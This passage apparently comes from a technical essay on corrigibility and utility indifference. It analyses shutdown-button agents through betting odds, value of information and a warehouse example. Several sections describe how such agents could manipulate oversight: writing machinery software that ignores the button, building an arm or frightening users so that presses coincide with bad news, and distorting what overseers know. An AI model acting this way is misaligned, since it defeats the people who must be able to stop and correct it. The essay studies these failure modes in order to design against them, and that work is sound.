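When the compensation depends on a random fault, the agent bets at the right odds on whether the button will be pressed, but still at the wrong odds on whether the fault will occur. Fallenstein imagined how a clever agent might try to exploit this. Suppose the chance that a fault will block the shutdown signal is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The agent finds a businessperson ten times as rich as it is and promises to make sure somebody presses the button. If the signal gets through, the agent will give the businessperson everything it owns. If the fault blocks the signal, the businessperson will give the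 agent everything they own.

The businessperson sees an almost certain profit. The agent acts as if the fault is certain to occur if somebody presses the button, so it expects to gain ten times its present wealth, but it loses everything. The deal depends on the promise about the button, because the agent and the businessperson disagree about the fault only if the button is pressed.

The agent can lose money this way even if it doesn't control the button. In the warehouse, a fault blocks 1% of signals and somebody presses the button 40% of the time. The agent's effective probability of a fault is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.406, so it will pay up to about $0.40 for a ticket that is worth one cent on average.

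### Moving the compensation moves the bad bets

An agent that receives its compensation at the moment its goal changes offers fair odds on both the press and the fault. But it acts as if it will keep pursuing the old goal after a press, so it will bet at any odds that it will never stop pursuing that goal.

The table shows the most that an agent of each of the three designs would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a given event happens. In the warehouse, the chance of an inspection is 0.5, and the manager presses the button only if an inspector comes.

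| The ticket pays $1 if | Average value | Compensation tied to the press | Compensation tied to the fault | Payment at the moment of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| An inspector comes | $0.50 | $0.17 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Somebody presses, but a fault blocks the signal | $0.004 | $0 | $0.40 | $0.004 |
| Somebody presses, but the agent carries on shipping orders | $0.004 at most | $0 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

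The last ticket is almost worthless, because the button is meant to stop the agent from shipping orders. If the signal never fails, the ticket is worthless, but the agent that receives a payment at the moment of change will still pay up to $0.40 for it. This agent can take a certain loss without an overseer's help. Its effective belief assigns a probability of 0.4 to something that cannot happen, which a weight could never do.

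Under this design, the agent therefore offers fair odds if the trader pays as soon as somebody presses the button, but badly wrong odds if the payment depends on what the agent does afterwards. An operator could try to limit the damage by letting the agent bet on the button but forbidding contracts that depend on what it does later. That would rule out much ordinary business, such as agreeing to pay a penalty if the agent fails to deliver next month's orders.

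In the design with compensation tied to the press, an operator would have to forbid many more bets. The inspection ticket doesn't mention the button, but the agent values it at a third of its true worth because inspections and presses tend to occur together. A trader could buy such tickets from the agent for $0.20 and make $0.30 on each, on average. The operator would need to identify every event that makes a press more or less likely.

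### Taking money from the two subagents

Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents avoid this error about inspections because neither treats the button's state as evidence about the inspector. But the button's state is strong evidence about the inspector, so, as a commenter on the proposal pointed out, the agent could lose money to anyone who recognised the correlation.

In the warehouse example, a trader offers the agent an inspection ticket for $0.45, with a full refund if anybody presses the button. The subagent with the normal goals is certain that nobody will press and gives an inspection a probability of one half, so it wants the ticket. The shutdown subagent is certain that somebody will press and the ticket will be refunded, so it has no reason to veto the purchase. But the true chance of an inspection when nobody presses is only one in six, so the agent loses about $0.28 on average each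 time the bet goes ahead.

If the shutdown subagent values money at all, a trader can do even better by selling a ticket that pays $1 if *no* inspector comes and is refunded if nobody presses the button. The shutdown subagent values the ticket at $0.50, and the normal subagent expects a refund. Since the manager only presses the button when an inspector has come, the ticket can never pay out, and the agent loses the full price whenever somebody presses the button.

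Giving the subagents different amounts of bargaining power would not prevent these losses. Even if their combined probability of a press were correct, they would still treat the press and the inspection as independent.

The reply to the commenter was that this problem might not be fatal, because an agent that lets people correct it will probably be inefficient in some ways. It also suggested fixing the problem by adding another subagent that models the world accurately and cares only about making money from bets with the other subagents. In the warehouse, this subagent would sell the normal subagent its inspection tickets before any outsider could, so the profits would stay inside the agent. The agent's overall odds should then become sensible.

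The reply left open whether the new subagent would give the agent a reason to interfere with the button, which is a serious gap. The original two subagents leave the button alone because each has a false model of it, but the new one would have an accurate model. It would also repeatedly win its bets against them, and if those bets are for influence over the agent, its influence would keep growing.

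### Whose mistake it is

One objection is that none of these bets is a mistake. People who insure their houses pay more in premiums than they get back on average, but insurance is still sensible because a dollar is worth more to them after a fire. The warehouse agent cares four times as much about money on an inspection day, so an inspection ticket is a kind of insurance for it.

In Baccelli's surgeon example, a downhearted husband thinks his wife's operation has an even chance of success, and he would enjoy money half as much if she died. Suppose he pays $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if she lives. He loses $0.10 on average, but by his own valuation he gains, because 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.60 × ½ = 0.05. A devastated husband, to whom nothing would matter after her death, could stake his house on her survival to win a dollar, because he wouldn't care about losing the house if she died. Neither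 man has miscalculated, and neither would change his mind if somebody showed him the average loss.

The objection is a sound defence of the agent's rationality, but the warehouse agent is betting with its owner's money, while the husband is betting with his own. For an owner who values a dollar equally on every day, buying the inspection ticket at $0.45 is a loss of $0.25, even though the agent counts it as a gain of 0.08. The weight was meant to make the agent prepare and did not reflect anything the owner wanted. Similarly, pressing a shutdown button does not make people stop caring about a million paperclips, or about the money the agent gave to the businessperson.

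The owner's values could make the bet a good one. If a failed inspection brought a fine that had to be paid in cash the same day, a dollar might be worth four times as much to the owner when an inspector came. The weight would then accurately describe the owner's interests, and the original agent would be making bad bets. Since the changed agent's probabilities are correct in either case, we can tell whether its bets are mistakes only by comparing its weights with those of the person who bears the losses.

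### Paying in something the edit left alone

The agent offers odds of 50% because the weight applies to the money as well as to the inspection. Suppose the designer also gives it a use for tokens, and values a token at 1 on every kind of day. For an inspection ticket that costs c tokens and pays one token, the expected gain is

0.2 × (1 − c) − 0.8 × c = 0.2 − c

The agent now pays up to 0.20, the true probability. It still prepares for inspections as if they had an even chance of happening, since the weight on the warehouse outcomes hasn't changed. No single false belief would produce both the preparations and the bets. The edit as a whole fails the test for being equivalent to a false belief because the ratio is 1 for the gap between a token and no token on an inspection day, but 4 for the gap between passing and failing.

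If the price and the prize are in different currencies, the highest acceptable price can be above or below both of these figures.

| | Prize of one dollar | Prize of one token |
|---|---|---|
| Price in dollars | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Price in tokens | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A dollar that the agent keeps whatever happens is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 to it, and a token is worth 1. These two values account for all four prices. The prices are consistent with one another, so a trader can't guarantee the agent a loss by switching between currencies.

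In the version of Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot where only the drinks reward depends on a human check, the penalty for asking for identification is an unscaled currency of this kind. If winnings and losses from a bet on a check were added to that part of its reward, the robot would use the true odds of 1 in 100. If the bet affected only the drinks reward, the robot would bet on a check at any odds.

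The tokens restore normal odds only while the agent can't exchange them for anything the weight covers. If it could swap a token for a dollar after the inspector arrived, a token would be worth 4 on an inspection day too, and the agent would go back to paying up to 0.50. Most things people use to settle bets are valuable because of what they can buy. So a designer who wants the agent to bet sensibly with money can't apply the weight to anything money can buy, which in a business leaves very little to apply it to.

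## Predicting what the changed agent will pay to learn and to prepare for

Suppose the inspectors sell advance notice of their visits, so the warehouse agent can find out today whether one of them is coming tomorrow. With notice, the original agent would prepare for inspections and ship orders on all other days, which has an expected utility of 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. Without notice it never prepares and expects 3.2. It would therefore pay up to 1.2 for notice. This is the *value of information*, the most an agent would pay to observe something before it chooses:

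Value of information = Σ P(e) · max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

The sum runs over the possible results e of the observation, and "max" picks out the best act. An agent that looks first can choose a different act after each result, instead of having to choose one act for all of them.

For the changed agent, with its weight of 4 on an inspection, notice raises expected utility from 4.8 to 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8, a gain of 3.2. If the fee is in money, the weight applies to the fee too. Paying a dollar whether or not there is an inspection lowers this agent's expected utility by 1.6, so it will pay at most 3.2 / 1.6 = 2.0. An agent with the original goals that believed the chance of an inspection was 0.5 would pay the same, because notice would raise its expected utility from 3 to 5.

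If the agent can pay in tokens, which the weight does not affect, it will pay up to 3.2 for notice of the inspection. Notice is never worth more than 2.4 to an agent with the original goals, whatever it believes about the inspection, so a false belief can't explain the higher payment.

| Weight on an inspection | Effective probability | Most it will pay in money | Most it will pay in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
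| 1 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 8/3 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 3.2 |

A bigger weight doesn't always make the agent pay more for notice. The agent will pay the most money at an effective probability of 0.4, where it is close to changing its decision about whether to prepare. With a weight of 100, it will almost certainly keep preparing whatever it hears short of proof, so it pays very little money. The price in tokens stays at 3.2 because with notice the agent gets back its shipping days, which are worth as many tokens as before.

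### Evidence leaves the weight in place

The changed agent and the agent with the false belief responded alike to a single message about an inspection. They would do so after any evidence, because evidence changes probabilities but not weights. If the evidence is L times as likely when an inspector is coming as when none is, then

effective odds after the evidence = k · L · (true odds before) = k · (true odds after)

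The order and amount of evidence make no difference. With a weight of 4, the agent acts on four times the true odds on both the first day and the thousandth.

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study the same relationship between two people who start with different beliefs. They prove that a fixed formula converts one person's updated beliefs into the other's, whatever experiment both have seen. This requires that the two people agree on how likely each result would be in each state, and that neither rules out a state the other thinks possible. For the warehouse agent and an overseer with accurate beliefs, the conversion formula is the one for the effective belief, applied to the overseer's updated probability. With a weight of 4, the agent's effective probability falls below the threshold of 0.4 when the overseer's probability falls below 1/7. An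 overseer who knows the weight can therefore predict what the agent will do after any evidence.

The agent's willingness to pay for evidence follows from its effective belief in the same way. If it looks first, its expected utility is

Σ max Σ p(s) · k(s) · P(e | s) · u(s, a)

where the outer sum runs over results and the inner one over states. Replacing p(s) · k(s) with the effective belief q(s) divides the whole expression by the average weight, which is 1.6 in the warehouse. The expected utility without looking shrinks by the same factor, and so does the cost of a fee in money. The changed agent and the agent with the false belief therefore agree on the price of every observation, from a rumour to certain notice.

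### When free information does harm

*The Value of Knowledge*, by Brian Skyrms, sets out a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, a version of which Frank Ramsey had sketched in the 1920s. The theorem says that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it chooses. A table with a row for each possible result and a column for each act shows why. Each cell contains the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. An agent that looks first gets the best cell in every row, while one that doesn't look gets a single column, which can't add up to more than the best cells do.

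According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that looking at something does not change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello breaks this assumption when he lights a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match he was supposed to save. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to learn correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of what the evidence shows, and a compulsive loser who learns correctly but then picks the worst act available.

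The changed warehouse agent meets all these conditions by its own standards, so it never turns down free information. Its owner, however, expects it to learn correctly and then act on the wrong odds.

An agent with a weight of 2 on an inspection has an effective probability of one third for it, so it doesn't prepare. By the original utilities, this is the right choice and is worth 3.2. The agent then receives a free signal, which raises the true probability of an inspection to 0.35 with probability 0.4 and lowers it to 0.1 with probability 0.6.

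| True probability after the signal | Chance of this result | Effective probability | What the agent does | True value of that | True value of the best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.52 | Prepares | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.18 | Does not prepare | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The owner can now expect 0.4 × 2.1 + 0.6 × 3.6 = 3.0, which is 0.2 less than before the signal. The original agent would ignore this signal, since neither result takes it past 0.4. But the changed agent thinks the signal is useful and would pay up to 0.53 for it. If it paid 0.5, the owner would be left with 2.5.

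The harm comes from probabilities between 0.25, where this agent starts to prepare, and 0.4, where preparing starts to be worthwhile. With only these two acts available, free information can hurt the owner only if the agent would not have prepared without it. If the agent would already prepare, like the one with a weight of 4, information can only make it stop preparing, and it stops only when the true probability is low enough for stopping to be right. Information that reveals the state with certainty is always safe, because a positive weight never changes which act is best within a state.

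Evidence can do harm even when it brings the beliefs of the agent and its owner closer together on average. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that people with different starting beliefs expect any experiment to reduce their disagreement on average, and a more informative one to reduce it more. The harmful signal also reduces disagreement: the effective probability is 0.133 above the true one before the signal, and the gap averages 0.116 afterwards. The signal is still harmful because it moves the agent past the threshold at which it acts.

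An owner might still reason that the agent should decide because it has seen the signal and the owner hasn't. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines when this reasoning is sound. It proposes that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, that it be made with that person's opinions instead of one's own. If the other person is certain what their own opinions are, this preference makes sense only if one would adopt those opinions on learning what they were. The owner wouldn't adopt the agent's, because on learning that the agent was acting on a probability of 0.52, the owner would put the chance of an inspection at 0.35. So the owner would rather make some decisions without the signal than leave them to the agent with it, and whether to prepare is one of them. An owner who knows the weight can do better than either deciding without the signal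 or leaving the decision to the agent, by halving the agent's odds.

The weight also gives more power to anyone who controls what the agent sees. Suppose a consultant earns a fee whenever the warehouse prepares, and can choose any kind of honest report. The original agent prepares only when its probability is at least 0.4. Since its probabilities have to average 0.2, no kind of honest report can make it prepare more than half the time. The agent with a weight of 2 prepares at 0.25, so the right kind of report can make it prepare 80% of the time. The owner's expected utility then falls from 3.2 to about 2.0.

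Alonso and Câmara give an example in which providing complete information would backfire. A politician wants an official to work hard on a project whose benefit will be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the official's effort equals the benefit the official expects. The politician expects a benefit of 1.1, and the official expects 1.7. If a test revealed the exact benefit, the politician would expect the official's effort to fall to 1.1 on average. If the test revealed only whether the benefit is 1.5, the politician would expect average effort to rise to 1.8, because the politician thinks the encouraging result, "not 1.5", is much more likely than the official does.

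### A coin and a false belief about a coin

In a comment on the blog post *JFK was not assassinated* (2016), Armstrong gave an example that seems to break the equivalence. A designer wants an AI to act as if a coin has a 2/3 chance of landing heads. If the designer sets the AI's prior probability to 2/3, the AI will study the coin and the physics of tossing, and its estimate will drift back to 1/2. If the designer instead doubles the AI's rewards in worlds where the coin lands heads, the AI will act as if the chance were 2/3 however much it learns. Armstrong concluded that changing utilities and changing priors have the same effect only when the designer sets one of them to zero.

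The conclusion doesn't follow, because an agent can give heads a probability of 2/3 for different reasons. It might think the coin is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land heads five times in six, which averages out to 2/3. Studying the coin can refute that belief. Or it might know the coin is fair but believe it has had a hint about this toss, one that is twice as likely to favour heads if the coin will land heads as if it will land tails. Studying the coin can't refute the hint, because the hint is about how this toss will land and not about the coin itself.

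| Agent | Acts on this probability at first | After establishing that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the coin may be loaded | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Believes it has a hint about this toss | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Has doubled stakes on heads | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The goal change has the same effect as the false hint. If the agent learned instead that the coin lands heads three times in four, its true odds on heads would be 3 to 1 and its effective odds 6 to 1. Either way, the effect ends when the agent sees the coin land, because doubling odds of zero still gives zero.

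Armstrong had worried that changing one probability doesn't determine how related ones, such as correlations between events, should change, whereas changing utilities does so automatically. A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* had already given a general rule for this. The normal way to make X more likely is to multiply the probability of every world in which X is true by the same factor. Evidence for X has this effect, and it matches the change in utilities exactly.

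Expert forecasts leave the weight in place for the same reason. Suppose a perfectly reliable forecaster says the chance of an inspection is 0.35. The agent with a weight of 2 accepts the forecast but prepares as if the chance were 0.52. A person who had merely overestimated how often inspectors visit would correct the mistake on hearing the forecast. The false belief that imitates the weight would survive it, like the belief of someone who thinks they have a private tip the forecaster lacks. A designer who wanted a planted false belief to last would have to plant this kind, and whether training can do that is a separate question.

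### An agent that is certain nobody killed Kennedy

Evidence cannot change a weight of zero. Armstrong's post describes an agent that assigns a prior probability of zero to the assassination of President Kennedy. If the agent had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service home. Just after the shooting, it would have concluded that the films were fake, the witnesses were deluded, and the body belonged to a twin or an actor.

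Over time the agent becomes harder to tell apart from anyone else. Every attempt to expose the conspiracy fails, so the agent stops expecting anyone to confess. It starts to expect new evidence to point to an assassination, because conspirators this thorough would make sure of that. If it investigates for long enough, even a perfect conspiracy becomes less plausible than a miracle, such as Lee Harvey Oswald missing and the president's head exploding at the same moment for unrelated natural causes. If it then looks for other miracles and finds none, it concludes that this one was unique and will never happen again, so it predicts almost the same future as someone who accepts the ordinary history.

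This sequence follows from ordinary updating among the possibilities the agent has left. Suppose that, given no assassination, the agent starts out thinking a conspiracy is a million times as likely as a miracle, and that a thorough search has a 90% chance of exposing a conspiracy if there is one. Each fruitless search then divides the odds of a conspiracy by ten. After six searches the two explanations are equally likely, and after seven the miracle is ten times as likely.

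Armstrong noted in a comment that the agent's errors are greatest after a moderate amount of investigation. An agent that has barely investigated gets little wrong, since Kennedy's death doesn't affect most decisions. After a little research it believes in extraordinarily efficient government conspiracies, and after more it believes in miracles generally. More data could therefore worsen the effects of a false certainty before reducing them.

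The corresponding goal change gives the agent the same utility in every world where somebody assassinated Kennedy. The agent still knows that somebody did, but it plans for the worlds where nobody did, so it investigates conspiracies and miracles as the disbeliever does.

The changed agent will also pay a great deal for some information. Suppose a designer has multiplied the warehouse agent's inspection column by zero, and one in a thousand visitors who show an inspector's badge is an impostor. A background check is worth 5 if the visitor is an impostor and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.005 on average. The agent will pay up to 5 for each check, because money spent on checking a real inspector costs it nothing by its own standards and only the impostor case counts. For the same reason, it will pay nothing for certain notice of a real inspection.

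### The oracle that sees people reading its message

Armstrong wrote about Kennedy because of the oracle design, in which the AI gets a reward only if a random erasure hides its answer. The commenter V_V argued that a clever oracle would defeat this design. It would infer that nobody builds an oracle without meaning to read its answers, so the users must have some other way of getting the message, perhaps by reading its mind. It would then go back to choosing answers for their effect on the users.

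Armstrong replied that the oracle has no false beliefs to see through. It knows that people will almost certainly read its answer, but doesn't care about the worlds in which they do. Another commenter, gjm, pointed out that this doesn't resolve the problem. If the oracle acts exactly as if it believed its answer would be erased, and someone with that belief would draw far-fetched conclusions, the oracle will act as if it had drawn them too.

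The two later agreed, once they had separated what happens before the oracle sees anyone reading its message from what happens afterwards. Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time, and that after an erasure there is a one-in-a-million chance that the users get the message in some unknown way. When choosing its answer, the oracle considers only the worlds with an erasure. An answer designed to manipulate the users would help it in only one in a million of those worlds. If such an answer lost 1 unit of accuracy in each of the others, it would have to gain about a million units in that one to be worthwhile, so the oracle answers honestly.

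Suppose the oracle is still running when it sees the users act on its message. Among the worlds it cares about, only those with a leak fit this observation, so it acts as if a leak were certain. It does this "on the off-chance", as Armstrong puts it, even though it knows that the ordinary explanation, that no erasure happened, is about a hundred million times as likely. V_V's objection therefore holds for an oracle that keeps running, but not for the first answer, as long as leaks really are improbable.

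Armstrong's remedy is to reset the oracle after each message. Another commenter suggested that the oracle could believe that people had read its earlier messages but not that they would read the next one. Armstrong agreed that an oracle is easy to reset but thought that an AI acting on its own would be "more tricky", since it has to keep working after the supposedly impossible event.

### Preparing for a change of goals

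An agent's effective belief also determines how much it will spend on preparing for an event. A system that kept the warehouse permanently ready, without losing any shipping days, would lead to the same outcomes as perfect notice of inspections. The original agent would therefore pay 1.2 for it, and the agent with a weight of 4 would pay 2.0 in money. An agent that treats inspections as impossible would pay nothing.

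The same prediction applies to shutdown, where it has worse consequences. The 2015 shutdown agent, whose compensation depends on whether anyone presses the button, acts as if nobody will. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing software to control the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button. Theorem 6 of their paper shows that it won't if doing so lowers its normal utility, U_N, at all when nobody presses the button. If one action is better by ε under U_N given no press, and another is better by δ under the shutdown utility U_S given a press, the agent chooses the first, however small ε is and however large δ is.

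Some made-up numbers show how the compensation causes this. Suppose the software that responds to the button takes slightly longer to write.

| | Software that ignores the button | Software that stops the machines |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −50 | 0 |
| Correction added after a press | 100 − (−50) = 150 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| **Total if somebody presses** | **100** | **99** |

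The designers wrote U_S to penalize runaway machinery, and it does subtract 50. But the correction makes up for whatever the agent expects to lose under U_S, so it adds the 50 back. The agent scores higher by ignoring the button, even if somebody presses it. Increasing the penalty to a million would only increase the correction.

Soares and colleagues think this problem is harder to fix than the agent's incentive to manage the news. They wanted the agent to behave exactly like a U_N maximiser until somebody presses the button, and a U_N maximiser wouldn't use any resources to stop the machines. But they also wanted it to keep itself and its successors able to shut down, which requires some resources. They couldn't tell it to preserve that ability whatever it takes, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

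They write that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure. But tying the compensation to a random fault, or giving it at the moment of change, doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to prepare, because the new goal still cancels out of what the agent expects before the change.

A man is walking through London to Tower Bridge. He will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. He carries a radio receiver, and a woman elsewhere in the city has a transmitter with a button. If somebody presses it, his destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and he gets a payment, positive or negative, that keeps his expected earnings the same as just before the press.

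He can take the direct route or one that is a minute longer but passes near the cathedral. Suppose any press will come two hours before midnight.

| | Direct route | Route near the cathedral |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes from the bridge at that time | 20 | 21 |
| Minutes from the cathedral at that time | 30 | 10 |
| Earnings if nobody presses | £100 | £99 |
| Earnings if somebody presses, before the payment | £90 | £110 |
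| Payment | +£10 | −£11 |
| **Earnings if somebody presses** | **£100** | **£99** |

He takes the direct route, even if he is 90% sure that somebody will press the button. The woman with the transmitter would much rather he took the other route, which would get him to the right place almost 18 minutes sooner on average. He doesn't want to stop her from pressing the button, but he won't give up a minute to prepare for it.

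He also would not pay to learn whether she is going to press it, unless he could infer something else from the answer, such as where the traffic was bad. In the warehouse, the chance of an inspection is 0.5 and the manager presses the stop button only if an inspector comes, so a press implies an inspection. Advance word of a press would therefore be worth 1.4 to the original agent. An agent that receives its compensation at the moment of change would pay the same. The 2015 agent would pay nothing, because it acts as if it already knew the answer.

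## Checking for incentives to cause the event or manage the evidence

So far, the warehouse agent has not been able to affect whether an inspector comes. Suppose it can phone in an anonymous complaint about its own warehouse, which raises the chance of an inspection from 0.2 to 0.6. The agent with a weight of 4 on an inspection will prepare whether or not it calls. Calling gives it an expected utility of 0.6 × 24 = 14.4, and not calling gives it 0.2 × 24 = 4.8. It therefore calls, although its designer wanted it to be ready for inspections, not to cause them.

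### Why the zero of the utility scale starts to matter

If the designer subtracts 10 from every utility in the original table and then applies the weight, the agent tries to keep inspectors away. A passed inspection is now worth 4 × (6 − 10) = −16, and a day wasted on preparation is worth −10. Calling gives 0.6 × (−16) + 0.4 × (−10) = −13.6, and not calling gives 0.2 × (−16) + 0.8 × (−10) = −11.2.

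The subtraction makes no difference to an agent with a false belief. For example, an agent might have the original utilities but multiply the true odds of an inspection by 4. It would then act on a probability of 0.5 if it doesn't call and 6/7 if it does.

| Agent | Without the call | With the call | Gain from calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Goal change, weight 4 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 9.6 |
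| Goal change, after subtracting 10 | −11.2 | −13.6 | −2.4 |
| False belief | 3.0 | 5.14 | 2.14 |
| False belief, after subtracting 10 | −7.0 | −4.86 | 2.14 |

The difference comes from renormalising. When an act a can affect the probabilities, the changed agent's expected utility is

EU(a) = K(a) · Σ q(s; a) · u(s, a), where K(a) = Σ k(s) · p(s; a)

K(a) is the average weight. While the agent had no influence over the state, K was the same for every act, so we could divide by it and forget it. The phone call raises K from 1.6 to 2.8. Subtracting z from every utility therefore takes 1.6z off the value of not calling and 2.8z off the value of calling. For the agent with the false belief, the probabilities add up to 1 either way, so both options lose z. (This also gives an observer with access to the agent's phone a way to tell the two agents apart.)

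A constant that depends on the state also matters when the agent can influence which state occurs. A bonus of 50 for any inspection changed none of the agent's choices when it couldn't bring an inspector in. With a phone, the bonus adds 0.4 × 50 = 20 to the expected utility of calling.

The designer could look for a zero point, z, that makes the agent indifferent to calling. The gain from calling is 9.6 − 1.2z, so subtracting 8 would work. But if a passed inspection later became worth 9 instead of 6, z would need to be 12, and an agent still using 8 would start calling again.

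Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for a shutdown button with a fixed reward c for shutting down. Suppose normal operation has a utility of 100 and there is a 40% chance that somebody will press the button. The agent can reassure people, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 70%. Either action reduces the utility of normal operation to 99. The agent gains by reassuring people if c is below 97, and by alarming them if c is above 101. As the utility lost through manipulation falls, the range of c in which the agent does neither shrinks towards 100. Holtman's car factory showed the same pattern when electric cars were worth slightly too little or too much.

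Even a perfectly chosen c goes out of date as the agent's prospects change. Winning a lottery gives the agent more to lose from shutdown, while a setback gives it less, so after a setback it would press the button itself to collect the utility of being shut down. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that rescaling the two utilities can work "for a single moment".

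The problem isn't specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a blog post, compares it to a gamble that pays $100 or $10. A gambler would accept a lower prize of less than $10 in exchange for raising the chance of winning $100 from 10% to 50%. If both prizes were $100, the gambler would gain nothing from changing the odds. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

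### What compensation removes and what it adds

With the correction, the 2015 shutdown agent maximises E[U_N | no press; a], its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button. This removes the zero-point problem, so the agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely for its own sake.

But the agent can still affect which worlds have no button press. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

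| | Watch the toss | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 0 | 10, after compensation for the press |
| **Expected utility** | **5** | **10** |

With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. The expected normal utility given no press is therefore 10, and the correction gives the agent that amount after tails. The agent is *managing the news* by making bad news coincide with an event it treats as impossible, as if that prevented the bad news.

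The agent knows that building the arm leaves tails as likely as before, but its edited utility function assigns a utility of 10 to tails plus a press. An agent with the original goals would build the arm only if it was certain that nobody would press the button and judged acts by how good the news of them would be. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which judges acts in that way and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news".

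The odds against the good news make no difference. An agent could buy a lottery ticket and build a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Given that the button isn't pressed, the ticket has won, so the agent values this plan as highly as the jackpot.

An agent that can't reach its own button can get people to press it. In the 2025 account, the agent terrifies its user whenever it has a setback, so that presses coincide with setbacks. Suppose the agent's project is worth 100 if it goes well and 20 after a setback, and the two are equally likely. If nobody will press the button in either case, the agent expects 60. If it plans to frighten the user into pressing after every setback, it expects 100. Fear and destruction are useful to the agent only because they lead to a press.

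Conversely, if an arm already presses the button when the coin lands heads, the agent gains by removing the arm. Soares and colleagues point out that if programmers tend to shut an agent down after what it regards as very good news, the agent would have a reason to change the programmers.

### What an agent might try to influence

A button gives an agent four possible targets:

- **The event**, meaning whether anyone presses the button.
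- **Its correlation with bad news**, meaning whether people press after bad outcomes or after good ones.
- **The agent's own observations**, including its sensor readings and its estimates of how much utility to expect.
- **The overseers' evidence**, meaning what the people with the button know about the agent.

The warehouse example shows that the correlation can matter to the agent even when the event does not. In the earlier case, the chance of an inspection is 0.5, and the manager presses the stop button during 80% of inspections and at no other time. The 2015 agent doesn't prepare and values its position at 3.33. If it could get the manager to press on 80% of quiet days instead, and never during an inspection, the chance of a press would still be 40%. But an inspection would then happen in five-sixths of the worlds without a press, so the agent would prepare and value its position at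 5.

A fixed shutdown reward gives the agent an incentive to influence the correlation as well as the event. If shutdown is worth 5 in the coin example, the arm raises expected utility from 5 to 7.5, because the agent gets 5 instead of 0 after tails.

The 2015 model defines a press as something the agent observes, so after tails, a false signal on the agent's input line would earn the same compensation as a real press. A designer can avoid this by defining the press in terms of the physical button, but then has to specify what counts as the button.

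An agent usually influences its overseers' evidence in order to influence the event or the correlation, but it can also do so when it has no interest in either. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Users can decide well whether to stop only if the chatbot hasn't distorted what they know. Removing the chatbot's reason to prevent a stop request doesn't give it a reason to explain what it is doing, so it won't explain if that takes even a little time away from its normal goal.

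### Stand-in events

Armstrong and O'Rourke's results about effective disbelief apply only to unriggable events. If an event is *riggable*, meaning that the agent's choices can change its probability, the constant c in "c if Z occurs, R otherwise" can give the agent a reason to cause or prevent Z. Similarly, if the concert robot earned rewards only when a human checked, and could attract checks by behaving oddly, it would do so. One repair is to make the utility depend on a different event that the agent can't influence.

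Suppose the warehouse's 20% chance of being inspected without a complaint comes from a random list drawn up in advance. The designer could put the weight of 4 on "this warehouse is on the list" instead of on "an inspector comes". Calling now gives 0.2 × 24 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, because the extra inspections don't get the weight of 4. The gain over not calling is 2.4. If the designer subtracts 10 before applying the weights, the values are −8.8 and −11.2, and the gain is still 2.4. The average weight is 1.6 for both acts, so the goal change is again equivalent to a false belief that the warehouse has an even chance of being on the list.

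The agent still calls because, under its original goals, a passed inspection is worth 6 and a wasted day of preparation is worth 0. A stand-in event removes only the incentive that the edit added.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe two general ways to construct stand-in events. One is to use what would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. For the concert robot, "this person has a wristband" becomes "this person would have a wristband if the robot always asked for identification". Whether that is true depends only on the person's age, so the robot can't make a teenager a profitable customer by handing over a wristband. The default policy doesn't have to be a good one, because the robot only has to calculate its results, not follow it. Always asking for identification, for example, would earn the robot −1 per person.

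This method doesn't suit a shutdown button, because the button is supposed to give people control over the actual agent, and what they would have done under some default policy may differ from what they do. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other method therefore uses two unriggable events, one paired with the actual event and one with its opposite. In the concert example, these are "a human checked this person, who is an adult" and "a human checked this person, who is not". If the actual event becomes certain whatever the agent does, the agent pursues the goal attached to it. But the designer has to find suitable events, and the agent plans as if only the rare cases where they occur mattered.

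### Forcing the button's state

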